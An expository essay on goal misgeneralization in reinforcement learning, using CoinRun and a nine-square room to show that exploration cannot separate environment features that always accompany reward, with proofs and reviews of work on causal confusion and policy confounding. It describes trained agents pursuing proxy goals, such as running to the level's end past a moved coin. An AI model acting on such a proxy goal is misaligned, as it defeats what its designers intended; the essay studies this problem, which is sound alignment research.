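# Why an agent's own exploration cannot separate environment features that always come with reward

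## What a reinforcement learner controls and what it only observes

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to numerical rewards. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some moving, that kill the character on contact. Only the coin gives a reward. An attempt, or *episode*, ends when the character touches the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

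The designers want the program to learn to get the coin. In training, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so the program earns a reward whenever it reaches the end and never otherwise. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" therefore fit its experience equally well. Playing longer does not help the program distinguish them. One program that Cobbe and colleagues trained encountered about two million different levels, and the coin lay at the far right in every one. The two goals require different behavior only when somebody moves the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that trained programs then mostly run past the coin to the end.

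A reinforcement learner chooses its own actions. Whether it can use them to clear up such a confusion, as a scientist would with an experiment, depends on which parts of the situation those actions can affect.

### Rewards, features and proxies

The program that learns is the *agent*, and everything it deals with is its *environment*. A *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment: in CoinRun, the character's position and speed, the platforms, the obstacles and the coin. An *action* is one of the moves open to the agent. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, that is, to a state, the action the agent takes there and the state that follows. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's task as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.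 Many authors also discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the value of a policy π

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over whatever chance enters the game.

The agent receives a number after each step but never sees the rule that produces it. In the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used, the number is 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high numbers come more often.

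A *feature* is a property of the state, such as where the coin is or whether the character stands at the right-hand end. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, which is exactly what CoinRun rewards. A *proxy* is a feature or goal that coincides with the reward in training but is not what the designer wants. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, expresses the two candidate goals as reward functions. One gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and the other gives 1 when it first gets to the right of the level. There can be more than two candidates. The coin also lies next to a tall wall, so Langosco and colleagues had to run extra tests to find out whether their agent was heading right or heading for the wall.

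Under one definition, *goal misgeneralization* happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward there because it acts as though it were pursuing some other reward function. This can be made precise by comparing how likely the agent's path is under a policy that pursues some goal with how likely it is under an arbitrary policy. In a small test world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location was classified as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, while one that got stuck after its starting point changed scored 0.07. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further training would bring out that capability. Under either definition, the reward may be entirely correct. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for getting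 the coin, and the difficulty comes from what always accompanies the coin.

It matters whether training rarely separates the coin from the end of the level or never does. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to eat apples and dodge monsters, and that could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Yet in training it had received rewards for eating some apples and never for picking up a shield. The data were therefore enough to show which of the two was rewarded, but the training made too little use of them. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the data cannot show which of the two is rewarded. In standard terms, the reward function is not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of such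 data would determine it.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues sort training situations by this criterion. A *level* is one generated instance of an environment, with its own layout. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese is in the corner, the best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, so the level gives no training signal against a mouse that seeks only the corner. Levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals. Most of their theory concerns training sets in which a small share α of the levels is distinguishing; in CoinRun with the coin always at the end, α = 0.

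### Observing and intervening

Falling air pressure lowers the needle of a barometer and also brings storms, so someone watching the needle can predict storms well as long as nobody touches the instrument. The barometer has no effect on the weather, so pushing the needle down with a finger does not make storms more common.

Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, which means it sets a variable from outside, so that the variable's usual causes no longer determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as breaking the arrows that point into the variable and leaving the others as they were. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard notation for the contrast. P(storm | needle low) is the chance of a storm on days when the needle happens to stand low, and P(storm | do(needle low)) is the chance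 of a storm when someone has put it there. The first is high, and the second is the ordinary frequency of storms.

Choosing an action freely is not enough to make it an intervention on the variable of interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and then freely decides to set a barometer's needle to match it. Low needle readings still go with storms. If the experimenter had set the needle by rolling dice, the correlation would have disappeared. For the test to work, the needle's setting must not depend on the air pressure, and the experimenter's action must actually move the needle.

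### The causes at work in a level

CoinRun also has a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The level generator is at the top. It is code that builds a level from a random number called the seed. It draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. Arrows run from the generator to the coin's position and to the layout, which includes where the level ends. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the seed completely determines the level in Procgen, a suite of such generated games that includes CoinRun. According to *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), the process is "both uncontrollable and unobservable", because its only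 input is a seed.

Play starts after all this. At each step, an arrow runs from the state to the action through the policy. The action, the old position and the layout together determine the new position. The new position and the coin's location determine whether the character touches the coin, and the reward depends on that. Someone who thinks the reward comes from reaching the end of the level would instead draw arrows into the reward from the character's position and the location of the end, and leave the rest of the graph the same.

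Deng and colleagues draw decision problems as causal diagrams and mark each action with a small hammer to show that the policy intervenes on it. An intervention affects only what lies downstream along the arrows. An agent's actions therefore determine where its character goes and what it bumps into, but not where the generator puts the coin or the end of the level. Those two locations share a cause that always puts them together, just as air pressure links a barometer's needle to a storm. The agent can observe both from anywhere it can reach, but it cannot move them apart.

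Someone has to change the level generator to move the coin. Cobbe and colleagues wrote a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random over each level's platforms. As in CoinRun, the agent has no influence over where the coins start, but they are no longer always at the right-hand end.

### A room with nine squares

In a platform game, a lucky jump might let the agent touch the end wall and miss the coin. A smaller example, a room of three by three squares, removes this doubt. The agent starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right; a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The coin is always at the top right. The agent touches the coin by stepping onto its square, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

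The state consists of two features, the agent's square and the coin's square. These have 9 × 9 = 81 combinations, but training contains only the nine in which the coin is at the top right. One candidate reward function, "coin", gives a reward of 1 for stepping onto the coin's square, wherever that is. The other, "top-right corner", gives a reward of 1 for stepping into that corner, whether or not the coin is there.

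| Step | "Coin" pays | "Top-right corner" pays |
|---|---|---|
| Into the corner, with the coin there | 1 | 1 |
| Into another square, with the coin in the corner | 0 | 0 |
| Into the corner, with the coin elsewhere | 0 | 1 |
| Onto the coin's square, with the coin outside the corner | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows are *separating transitions*, steps at which the two candidates give different rewards. Training consists of steps from the first two rows. The six shortest paths to the coin each take four moves, two up and two right. With γ = 0.9, each has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73, under both candidates, and a ten-move path has a return of about 0.39 under both. Bad policies, like good ones, therefore have the same return under either candidate, which is more than Abdel Sadek and colleagues require of a non-distinguishing level.

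The agent can break some correlations in this room by changing how it moves. Suppose that it always goes up twice and then right twice. It then enters the corner from the left every time, so arriving from the left predicts reward as reliably as the coin does. The agent can find out that the direction is irrelevant by going right first. Its own habit produced that correlation, whereas the generator produced the correlation between coin and corner.

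The agent also can't test whether the reward comes from the coin or the corner, because the episode ends when it reaches them. If the coin disappeared on contact and the episode continued, the agent could leave the corner and return. A second reward would show that the corner was the source, and its absence would show that the coin was.

### The question and five answers

*Exploration* means choosing actions to gain information rather than immediate reward. Can an agent in this room learn by exploring whether the coin or the corner gives the reward? If two features always come with reward together and the agent's own actions cannot make the reward function identifiable, what has to be added from outside the agent?

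One view is that an agent can separate features that always come with reward by acting. According to *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), an agent that controls its actions can intervene to eliminate spurious correlations, and Volodin, Wichers and Nixon design rewards for such interventions in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020). The opposite view, which has a short proof, is that no way of acting can break a correlation that the environment itself fixes. A third view is that the learner's prior knowledge lets it tell the features apart. Commenters on the essay *causal confusion as an argument against the scaling* hold a similar view, since they expect a model to learn a good deal about cause and effect from human writing. A fourth view is that designers must vary the training environment until the features occur apart, and Abdel Sadek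 and colleagues study a training method that searches for levels where they do. The last view is that the learner should request a label, a comparison or a demonstration from a supervisor who knows what the reward is for.

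## The case that acting is enough to break false correlations

A learner that acts for itself has the reasons for its actions in its data, whereas someone who studies recordings of another person's behavior often cannot tell why that person acted. The view that acting is enough to break false correlations starts from this difference. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate it with an athlete and a coach. The athlete shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A close shot scores if the athlete is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each of them is healthy half the time. The coach cannot see injuries and finds in the match records that half of all close shots score. If the coach tells the athlete to shoot from close range every time, only a quarter of the shots will score, because half of them will come from an injured player. The athlete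 does not make this mistake, because the athlete knows when an injury hurts and learns from experience that close shots taken while healthy score half the time. That rate would be the same if the athlete took those shots on the coach's orders.

The athlete's health is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome. Schulte and Poupart prove that if the data include every direct cause X of an action A, then for any outcome Y

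P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a).

One argument is that whenever a learner gathers its own data, what usually follows an action is also what the action causes, because the learner's policy can depend only on what the learner observes. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining, and describe doing as the typical activity of reinforcement learning.

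Random actions can also reveal what an agent controls. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, gave simulated robots readings from their own bodies mixed with up to 100 irrelevant ones, some of which imitated the real readings. The robot ran 80 trials of 200 steps under a simple preset policy and 80 more with uniformly random actions, then kept only the readings that changed differently between the two sets. In the hardest version of a task in which an arm reaches for a target, a standard learning algorithm scored 8 with all the readings and 13 with readings chosen for their correlation with the actions. It scored 907 with the readings kept after comparing the two sets of trials, close to the 925 it scored when given the correct selection. The method matched the correct selection in 11 of 12 settings.

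Both results concern the effects of actions. An agent in the nine-square room can learn these effects correctly too, since stepping into the corner where the coin lies does give a reward of 1. But whether the coin or the corner causes the reward is a question about the state, and Schulte and Poupart apply their theorem only to interventions on actions. To answer that question by acting, the agent would have to bring about a state in which one feature is present without the other.

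### Paying an agent to disprove its own model

Volodin and colleagues built an agent that deliberately looks for such states. Their test world is a grid in which a character loses health at every step and dies when none is left. Food restores health, keys open chests, and opening a chest gives a reward. A button switches a lamp on and off, but the lamp affects nothing else. The agent's task is to find out which of these things influence which others, and its score in the game does not count.

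A hand-written function first turns each observation into a list of features, such as the character's health and the number of keys it holds. The learner then fits a linear model that predicts every feature at one step from all the features at the step before. A penalty pushes unnecessary weights toward zero, and each remaining large weight counts as an arrow in the causal graph G. The model's loss under a policy π, written L_π(G), is its expected squared prediction error, summed over an episode played with π. The fit identifies only which features predict which others. Whether the arrows are causal depends on which episodes the learner was trained on, and therefore on the policy that produced them.

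The agent needs no special experiments if some graph G* predicts perfectly under every policy and every other graph makes errors under at least one policy. Volodin and colleagues prove that uniformly random actions then produce enough data to find G*. Over a whole episode, random actions have some chance of matching those of any deterministic policy, so the loss under random actions is a weighted average of the losses under all the deterministic policies. None of these losses can be negative, so if the average is zero, each of them is zero. A graph that predicts perfectly under random actions therefore predicts perfectly under every policy, and only G* does that.

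This argument fails when no graph fits perfectly, because the best fit is then a compromise that depends on how the agent behaves. Volodin and colleagues give a small example in which the agent's first action leads to one of two states that look identical but have different successors. If the agent chooses the first state with probability p, the best fit has a loss of 2p(1 − p). It gives that state's successor a weight of p and the other successor a weight of 1 − p, so agents with different values of p fit different models to the same environment.

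The same thing can produce a false correlation. In another example, the agent can choose between two actions, and an episode ends with a reward of 1 at either of two places, B and C. The second action leads directly from the start to C. The first leads into a corridor of n states, where the first action moves the agent forward and the second sends it back to the start. B lies at the far end. The model has to predict the reward from two features alone:

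| Place | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1, but 0 with probability p | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1, but 0 with probability p | 1 | 1 |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 is correlated with reward at both B and C but is noisy, while Feature 2 predicts reward perfectly at C and fails completely at B. Volodin and colleagues compare Feature 2 to a rooster's crowing, which predicts the sunrise well for anyone who never leaves the farm.

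An agent that chooses its actions at random reaches B in only 1 of every 2ⁿ + 1 episodes, so the probability is of order 1/2ⁿ. If q is the share of episodes that end at B, the weights with the smallest expected loss are

w₁ = q / (p + q − pq) for feature 1, and w₂ = 1 − (1 − p)w₁ for feature 2.

With p = 0.1 and a corridor of ten states, random play reaches B about once in a thousand episodes, and the model gives feature 1 a weight of about 0.01 and feature 2 about 0.99. If the agent went to B half the time, the weights would be about 0.91 and 0.18. The agent has to visit B often because of the noise. Without it (p = 0), feature 1 gets the full weight for any q above zero, so a single visit to B is enough.

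Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct graph by its performance under the worst policy for it:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G).

This definition is *minimax*, meaning that it picks the graph whose largest loss over all policies is smallest. A model that relies on feature 1 has a loss of p at either place. A model that relies on feature 2 has no loss at C but a loss of 1 at B, and an agent that always takes the first action will expose that loss. The definition resembles the scientific standard that a causal claim should survive any experiment.

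Nobody can run every policy, so the agent searches for ones that expose errors in its model. It collects episodes with random actions, fits a graph to them, and then receives a new reward function designed to test that graph. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on this reward, and the learner refits the graph to the old and new episodes together. Volodin and colleagues tried three kinds of reward. "Edge" tests a single arrow. If the model contains an arrow by which feature i raises feature j, the reward is f_i − f_j, so the agent does best by making i high while j stays low. "Node" rewards the agent for bringing one feature to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before. The "Loss" reward equals the model's prediction error.

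Volodin and colleagues compared these rewards in three versions of the grid. In a 5 × 5 grid with randomly placed items, random play was enough to find the correct graph. In the other two versions, the character was usually holding a key when it ate. One had a fixed map where the character had to collect a key before it could eat. The other was a 10 × 10 grid where the food lay close to a key and far from the chest. They also sometimes made food appear in squares that had none, so "food while holding a key" predicted better health more reliably than "food" did. As a result, the model wrongly linked keys to better health. To disprove this link, the character had to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one.

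Each method had ten runs, with 8,000 episodes on the fixed map and 50,000 in the larger grid. Agents that played randomly or for the game's own reward hardly ever found the correct graph on the fixed map, and never did in the larger grid. Agents with intervention rewards found it more often. With the Edge and Loss rewards, the median number of episodes needed on the fixed map fell as the number of interventions rose from 0 to 5 to 20, and Loss worked best there. Edge and Node require choosing the right arrow or feature to test first. They stopped producing good policies as the environment became more complex, so Volodin and colleagues hardly tested them in the larger grid.

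The experiment is small, and its designers supplied the features, including the combination "food while holding a key", so the agent did not have to think of the hypotheses it tested. But the comparison isolates the effect of behavior well, because the learner and the environment stayed the same and the agent collected the missing evidence once it had a reason to.

### Correlations that come from the agent's own habits

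An agent that acts only to maximize reward can also mistake false correlations for causes, even though it gathers its own data. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, found that many algorithms make this mistake when they explore too little. Some of these algorithms are mathematically guaranteed, with high probability, to act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. But the guarantee covers rewards in the training environment, which an agent can collect by relying on false correlations. Lyle and colleagues proposed an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by interacting with the environment, and report that it avoided this mistake better than existing methods on a range of tasks.

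Sometimes the agent creates the correlation itself. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding* and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent starts at the left end, where it sees a green or purple signal. The signal is visible only there, but the agent can remember it. The agent then has to travel right and enter the goal of the same color. That goal gives a reward of +1, the other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1.

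At first the agent needs to remember the signal, because it wanders and may be anywhere in the maze after either color. With practice it settles on two shortest paths, an upper one after a green signal and a lower one after a purple signal. Its location then shows which color it saw. It can forget the signal and still enter the correct goal every time, as long as it never leaves these two paths.

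Suau and colleagues define the problem with the same do-notation as for the barometer. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent still takes into account, in this case its location. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

where the left side is the reward in the states that the policy π actually visits, and the right side is the reward if someone could place the agent in any state that shares Φ(s). The definition also covers the case in which the next state differs instead of the reward. An agent that follows its habit always gets +1 at the green goal. An agent that someone has put there might get +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

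To test for the habit, Suau and colleagues covered the middle of the maze, which they called the Frozen T-Maze, with ice that made the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. They had trained the agent without ice, using PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from episodes generated by its current policy. On the ice, its average return fell because it could no longer choose the correct goal after slipping. They also switched the color in the agent's memory and measured how much its choices changed. In the upper right-hand cell, the switch had a strong effect after 10,000 training steps but none by 100,000, which shows that the agent had learned to use the signal and then unlearned it.

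The remedies that Suau and colleagues tried all expose the learner to a wider range of paths. DQN, an algorithm that also learns from a store of older episodes, kept performing optimally with and without ice. The older episodes include the agent's early wandering, in which location and signal are not yet correlated. When they shrank the store from 100,000 steps to 10,000, it no longer held the early wandering, and performance on the ice declined. Performance recovered when the agent kept taking random actions 10% of the time instead of stopping them after 20,000 steps. PPO's performance also stopped declining when random moves replaced 20% of its actions.

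Random moves did not always help. In Key2Door, a second test world, the agent must pick up a key near the start of a corridor and carry it to a door at the far end. It always has the key by the time it gets near the door, so it can learn to walk through without checking whether it has the key. Suau and colleagues tested the agent by starting it near the door without the key, and it failed even after training with random noise. They write that they have no complete answer to policy confounding.

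*Deep SPI* (2025) extends the problem to agents that learn a model of their environment and plan within it. The model is reliable only near the paths where the agent gathered its data. A plan that goes too far from those paths can look good in the model but lead to a region of negative rewards in the real environment.

### Giving rare experiences more weight

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, followed up on these experiments and found a partial remedy in a quantity that many algorithms already compute. Let Q(s, a) be the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and let V be the average return it can expect given what it takes into account. The *advantage* is the difference, A = Q − V. Algorithms use it because it makes learning less noisy. Suau proves that it can also be written as

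A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the probability of this state and action among all those that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The first factor is close to zero for an experience that the agent has constantly and close to one for an experience that it almost never has.

Suau worked out an example for a version of Key2Door with seven locations, numbered from 0 to 6, in which the agent can see whether it holds the key but may learn to look only at its location. At location 6, moving right opens the door. With the key, this has a Q-value of 1, and without the key it has a Q-value of 0. The advantages depend on how reliably the agent makes the best move:

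| Chance of the best move | Chance of holding the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The algorithm strengthens or weakens each action in proportion to these numbers. If it uses Q-values, every arrival with the key strengthens "move right" by the same amount, and an arrival without the key changes nothing, because its value is zero. If it uses advantages, arrivals with the key soon have little effect, while the rare arrival without it strongly weakens "move right" for an agent that lacks the key. The second column may also explain why random noise was not enough in the earlier Key2Door experiment. Even an agent that makes one wrong move in ten almost never arrives at the door without the key.

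In all three of Suau's test worlds, agents trained on advantages did well both in training and after being forced off their usual paths, while agents trained on Q-values did well only in training. PPO failed on the ice even though it normally uses advantages. Suau suspects the cause is a routine step in which most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in every batch of data, which cancels the extra weight for rare experiences. In Key2Door, agents trained with this step did fail the test. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in two of the worlds but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

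Suau designed these worlds to bring out policy confounding, and draws no conclusion about more complex ones. The method also cannot weight an experience that is absent from the data, so it cannot help if the policy becomes so fixed that the agent never reaches the door without the key.

### Bonuses for exploring

Another remedy is to collect more of the rare experiences. Many exploration methods pay the agent a bonus for doing things it has seldom done. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared such a bonus with occasional random actions in a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach a neighboring corner along the same edge. In the test, it started in a corner that the best training route never touches. The agent with the bonus chose the action with the highest value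 of

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often it has taken action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The second term grows for as long as the agent neglects an action. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, both agents quickly learned the training route. Only the one with the bonus reliably found the best route from the new corner.

The agent in this grid stored a separate value for every square and action, so it could not confuse one feature with another. It failed only because it had not learned enough about part of the grid. Jiang and colleagues then built a version for neural networks, which directs the agent to states where more data would reduce its uncertainty and away from those that are merely unpredictable. In 2023 it was the first method of its type to match the best results on both Procgen and Crafter. Procgen is the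 suite that includes CoinRun, and Crafter is a survival game that generates a new world for each episode.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, give an example of exploration removing a false correlation. An agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to move to the center. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background color, so an agent that goes straight to the center learns that each color requires a particular move. In their experiment, a PPO agent solved all four versions perfectly but failed when the background was white. If the agent first visits the other arms, it sees every color with every correct move, and color no longer predicts which move is right. Exploration works here because the right move depends on the agent's position, which the agent can change even though it cannot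 change the background.

Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of steps in which the agent ignores reward and only explores. An ordinary episode then starts from wherever the agent ended up. The researchers trained agents on 200 layouts of a grid of four connected rooms and tested them on 200 layouts that the agents could not have encountered in training. Explore-Go improved the test results of both DQN and PPO.

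Agents that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the four rooms than the Explore-Go agents but did worse in the test. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate values. An agent that only passes through a state does not learn what would happen if it acted well from there, and if it learns a wrong value for the state, it may pick up a new false correlation to fit that value. An earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), reports that it improved generalization in some environments but not in others, and notes that inefficient exploration wastes much of the agent's experience.

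### Rare states and impossible ones

Weltevrede and colleagues call a state *reachable* if at least one policy has a nonzero probability of encountering it during training. In each of these worked examples, the false correlation broke down in some reachable state. Suau and colleagues designed the ice so that the paths it forces on the agent are also possible in the maze without ice, where the agent had stopped taking them. The character in Volodin and colleagues' grid could always have opened a chest and eaten without a key. The learner had difficulty because its policy seldom or never visited the states where the correlation broke down, and a better policy, a larger store of old episodes or a different weighting could make up for that.

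Volodin and colleagues' theorem about random play assumes the same condition, that every wrong graph makes errors under some policy. The condition fails in the nine-square room, because "reward comes from the coin" and "reward comes from the corner" both predict every reward correctly however the agent moves. Suau and colleagues note this difference themselves, writing that in Langosco and colleagues' experiments the designers built the correlation into the training environment, whereas in policy confounding the agent helps to create it. A bonus can make an agent go to B a thousand times more often, but the probability of entering the corner and finding no coin there is zero under every policy.

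## The case that no way of acting can break a correlation fixed by the environment

The nine-square room is one instance of a general result. If two reward functions give the same reward on every step that any policy can reach, an agent cannot tell them apart by exploring. The proof is short and covers every method of exploration.

### Why the odds never move

A *history* is the full record of an agent's training, with every state, action and reward in order, over as many episodes as the agent plays. Suppose that everything about the environment is settled except the reward function R. The probability that a policy π produces a history h is then a product, with one factor for the start of each episode and three factors for each step:

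P(h | R, π) = ∏ μ(s₁) × ∏ π(a | past) · p(s′ | s, a) · ρ_R(r | s, a, s′).

Here μ(s₁) is the probability that an episode starts in state s₁, which includes where the generator has put the coin. The factor π(a | past) is the probability that the agent chooses action a after everything it has experienced, in this episode and all earlier ones. The factor p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads from s to s′. The last factor, the only one that contains the reward function, is 1 if the recorded reward r equals R(s, a, s′) and 0 otherwise.

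*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses the same product without the reward factor, and defines a learning algorithm as a policy whose choices may depend on the whole past. So π covers an agent that changes its network after every episode, counts the actions it has neglected or designs tests of its own model, because the agent is still turning its past into a probability for each action.

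Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, agree on every reachable transition. The claim is that P(h | R₁, π) = P(h | R₂, π) for every history h and policy π.

If any μ or p factor in the product is zero, both sides are zero and the claim holds. If they are all positive, the environment can start where h starts and make every transition in h, so some policy would take each of these transitions with positive probability. The transitions are therefore all reachable, and R₁ and R₂ assign the same reward to each of them, which makes the ρ factors equal. The μ and p factors are equal because they do not involve the reward function. The π factors are equal because the agent bases its choices on the past, which is the same in both cases. The two sides are therefore equal.

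By Bayes' rule, a learner's odds between two hypotheses after seeing h are its prior odds multiplied by P(h | R₁, π) / P(h | R₂, π). This ratio is always 1, so the odds never change. The π factors would cancel even if the two reward functions differed somewhere. *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2013) uses this cancellation: if the learner's initial beliefs do not depend on its policy, its beliefs after a given history are the same for every policy that could have produced that history. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) splits the product in the same way for environments in which the next observation depends on a hidden state that tracks the past. The split requires only that the agent choose each action before it sees the outcome.

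Suppose a learner in the room starts with even odds between "coin" and "corner". Both predict every reward in training correctly, so each episode multiplies the odds by 1, and after a million episodes they are still even. Then someone moves the coin to the bottom right for a single episode. The agent goes right twice, lands on the coin and receives 1. "Corner" predicted 0 for that step, so it is ruled out. The agent's old route, up twice and right twice, would also have ruled it out, because it ends in the empty corner, where "corner" predicts 1 and the agent receives 0. But an episode spent in the left-hand column would not distinguish the two, because the agent still has to take a separating transition.

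The result also applies to neural networks, which do not calculate odds. Suppose two laboratories run the same training code in the room with the same random numbers, but one rewards the agent for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the corner. The agents receive identical rewards at every step, so their networks end up identical. Both laboratories then move the coin. If the network goes to the coin first with probability q, it does what the first laboratory wants with probability q and what the second wants with probability at most 1 − q. At least one of these probabilities is no more than one half. A different algorithm may have a different q, but no algorithm can reliably satisfy both laboratories.

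### One reachable difference is enough

Conversely, an agent can distinguish R₁ from R₂ if they differ at some reachable transition x. Because x is reachable, there is a possible starting state and a finite sequence of actions that lead to x with probability δ > 0. If a policy tries this sequence in every episode, the probability that it misses x in all n episodes is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Once the agent takes x, the reward it receives matches only one of the two functions.

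The agent does not need to know a sequence of actions in advance to try it. If it chooses at random among four actions, it plays any particular sequence of k actions with probability 1/4ᵏ. With the coin at the bottom right of the room in every episode, random play starts with "right, right" in 1 of 16 episodes on average, and the chance that it never does so in 100 episodes is below 0.2%. In a finite environment, exploration can therefore establish the reward for every reachable transition, but not for unreachable ones.

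Noise in the rewards slows learning but doesn't change what the agent can eventually learn. For two environments that differ only in their transition probabilities, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove a formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount that the data add to the logarithm of the odds in favor of the true environment. The formula multiplies the expected number of visits to each state and action by the average evidence from one visit, then adds up the results. The same calculation works for rewards. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers environments that share their transitions and have rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1. With this noise, a step for which one candidate predicts an average reward of 1 and the other predicts 0 adds an average of 0.5 to the log odds. Twenty visits add an average of 10,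 which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. If no policy can take a step for which the candidates predict different rewards, every term in the sum is zero, however long training lasts.

The converse holds only if episodes repeat. Suppose a level has one-way doors on the left and right, and the separating transition lies behind the right one. An agent that goes left first would never find it without a fresh start. Episodes also have to be long enough, since an agent can't reach a transition that takes 1,200 steps if the game stops after 1,000.

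The converse also requires the learner to see the features. Suppose half the levels have a red coin and half a blue one, and only one color gives a reward. A color-blind learner that always takes the coin is rewarded in half of its episodes, whichever color that is. The first result does not need this assumption, because a learner that sees less of the history cannot learn more from it.

Both results assume that the environment's probabilities, μ and p, stay the same during training and do not depend on which reward function is the true one. A designer who moves the coin changes μ. If the agent could carry the coin out of the corner, p would be different, and some separating transitions would become reachable.

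Finally, the learner in these proofs sees the reward for every step. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that a learner that sees only the discounted total for each episode would face two kinds of uncertainty about the reward, even if it knew the exact total for every possible episode. The first is what they call a mask of unreachable transitions, meaning that the reward on those transitions could take any value. The second is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is a function of the state that is zero at the start and end of an episode.

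Let Φ be 1 in the center of the room and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The agent then receives an extra 0.9 for stepping into the center and loses 1 on the next step. Because the loss comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.9, so the two cancel out. A learner that sees every reward would detect the extra reward and the later loss immediately, but it would still have no information about the reward for entering an empty corner.

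### Equal rewards and equal best policies

Training does not rule out "coin" or "corner" as the agent's goal, because both predict every reward correctly. It can also leave an agent with a goal that the rewards contradict. Langosco and colleagues concluded that their CoinRun agent had learned to move right. A reward function for "move right" would reward every step to the right, so the first unrewarded step to the right is enough to refute it, and the agent takes many. But an agent that moves as far right as it can, as fast as it can, also collects the coin in the training levels, so training does not penalize its policy.

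The room has a similar case with a third reward function, "homing". It gives a reward of 1/4 for a step that brings the agent closer to the top-right corner and -1/4 for a step that takes it farther away. The agent's first proper move rules out homing, because the agent receives 0 instead of 1/4 or -1/4. Yet homing has exactly the same best policies in training as the other two reward functions.

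| Reward function | Its predictions in training | Its best policies in training | Its best policies with the coin at the bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coin" | All correct | The six shortest paths to the corner | Right, right |
| "Corner" | All correct | The six shortest paths to the corner | Shortest paths to the corner that avoid the coin |
| "Homing" | Wrong from the first move | The six shortest paths to the corner | Shortest paths to the corner that avoid the coin |

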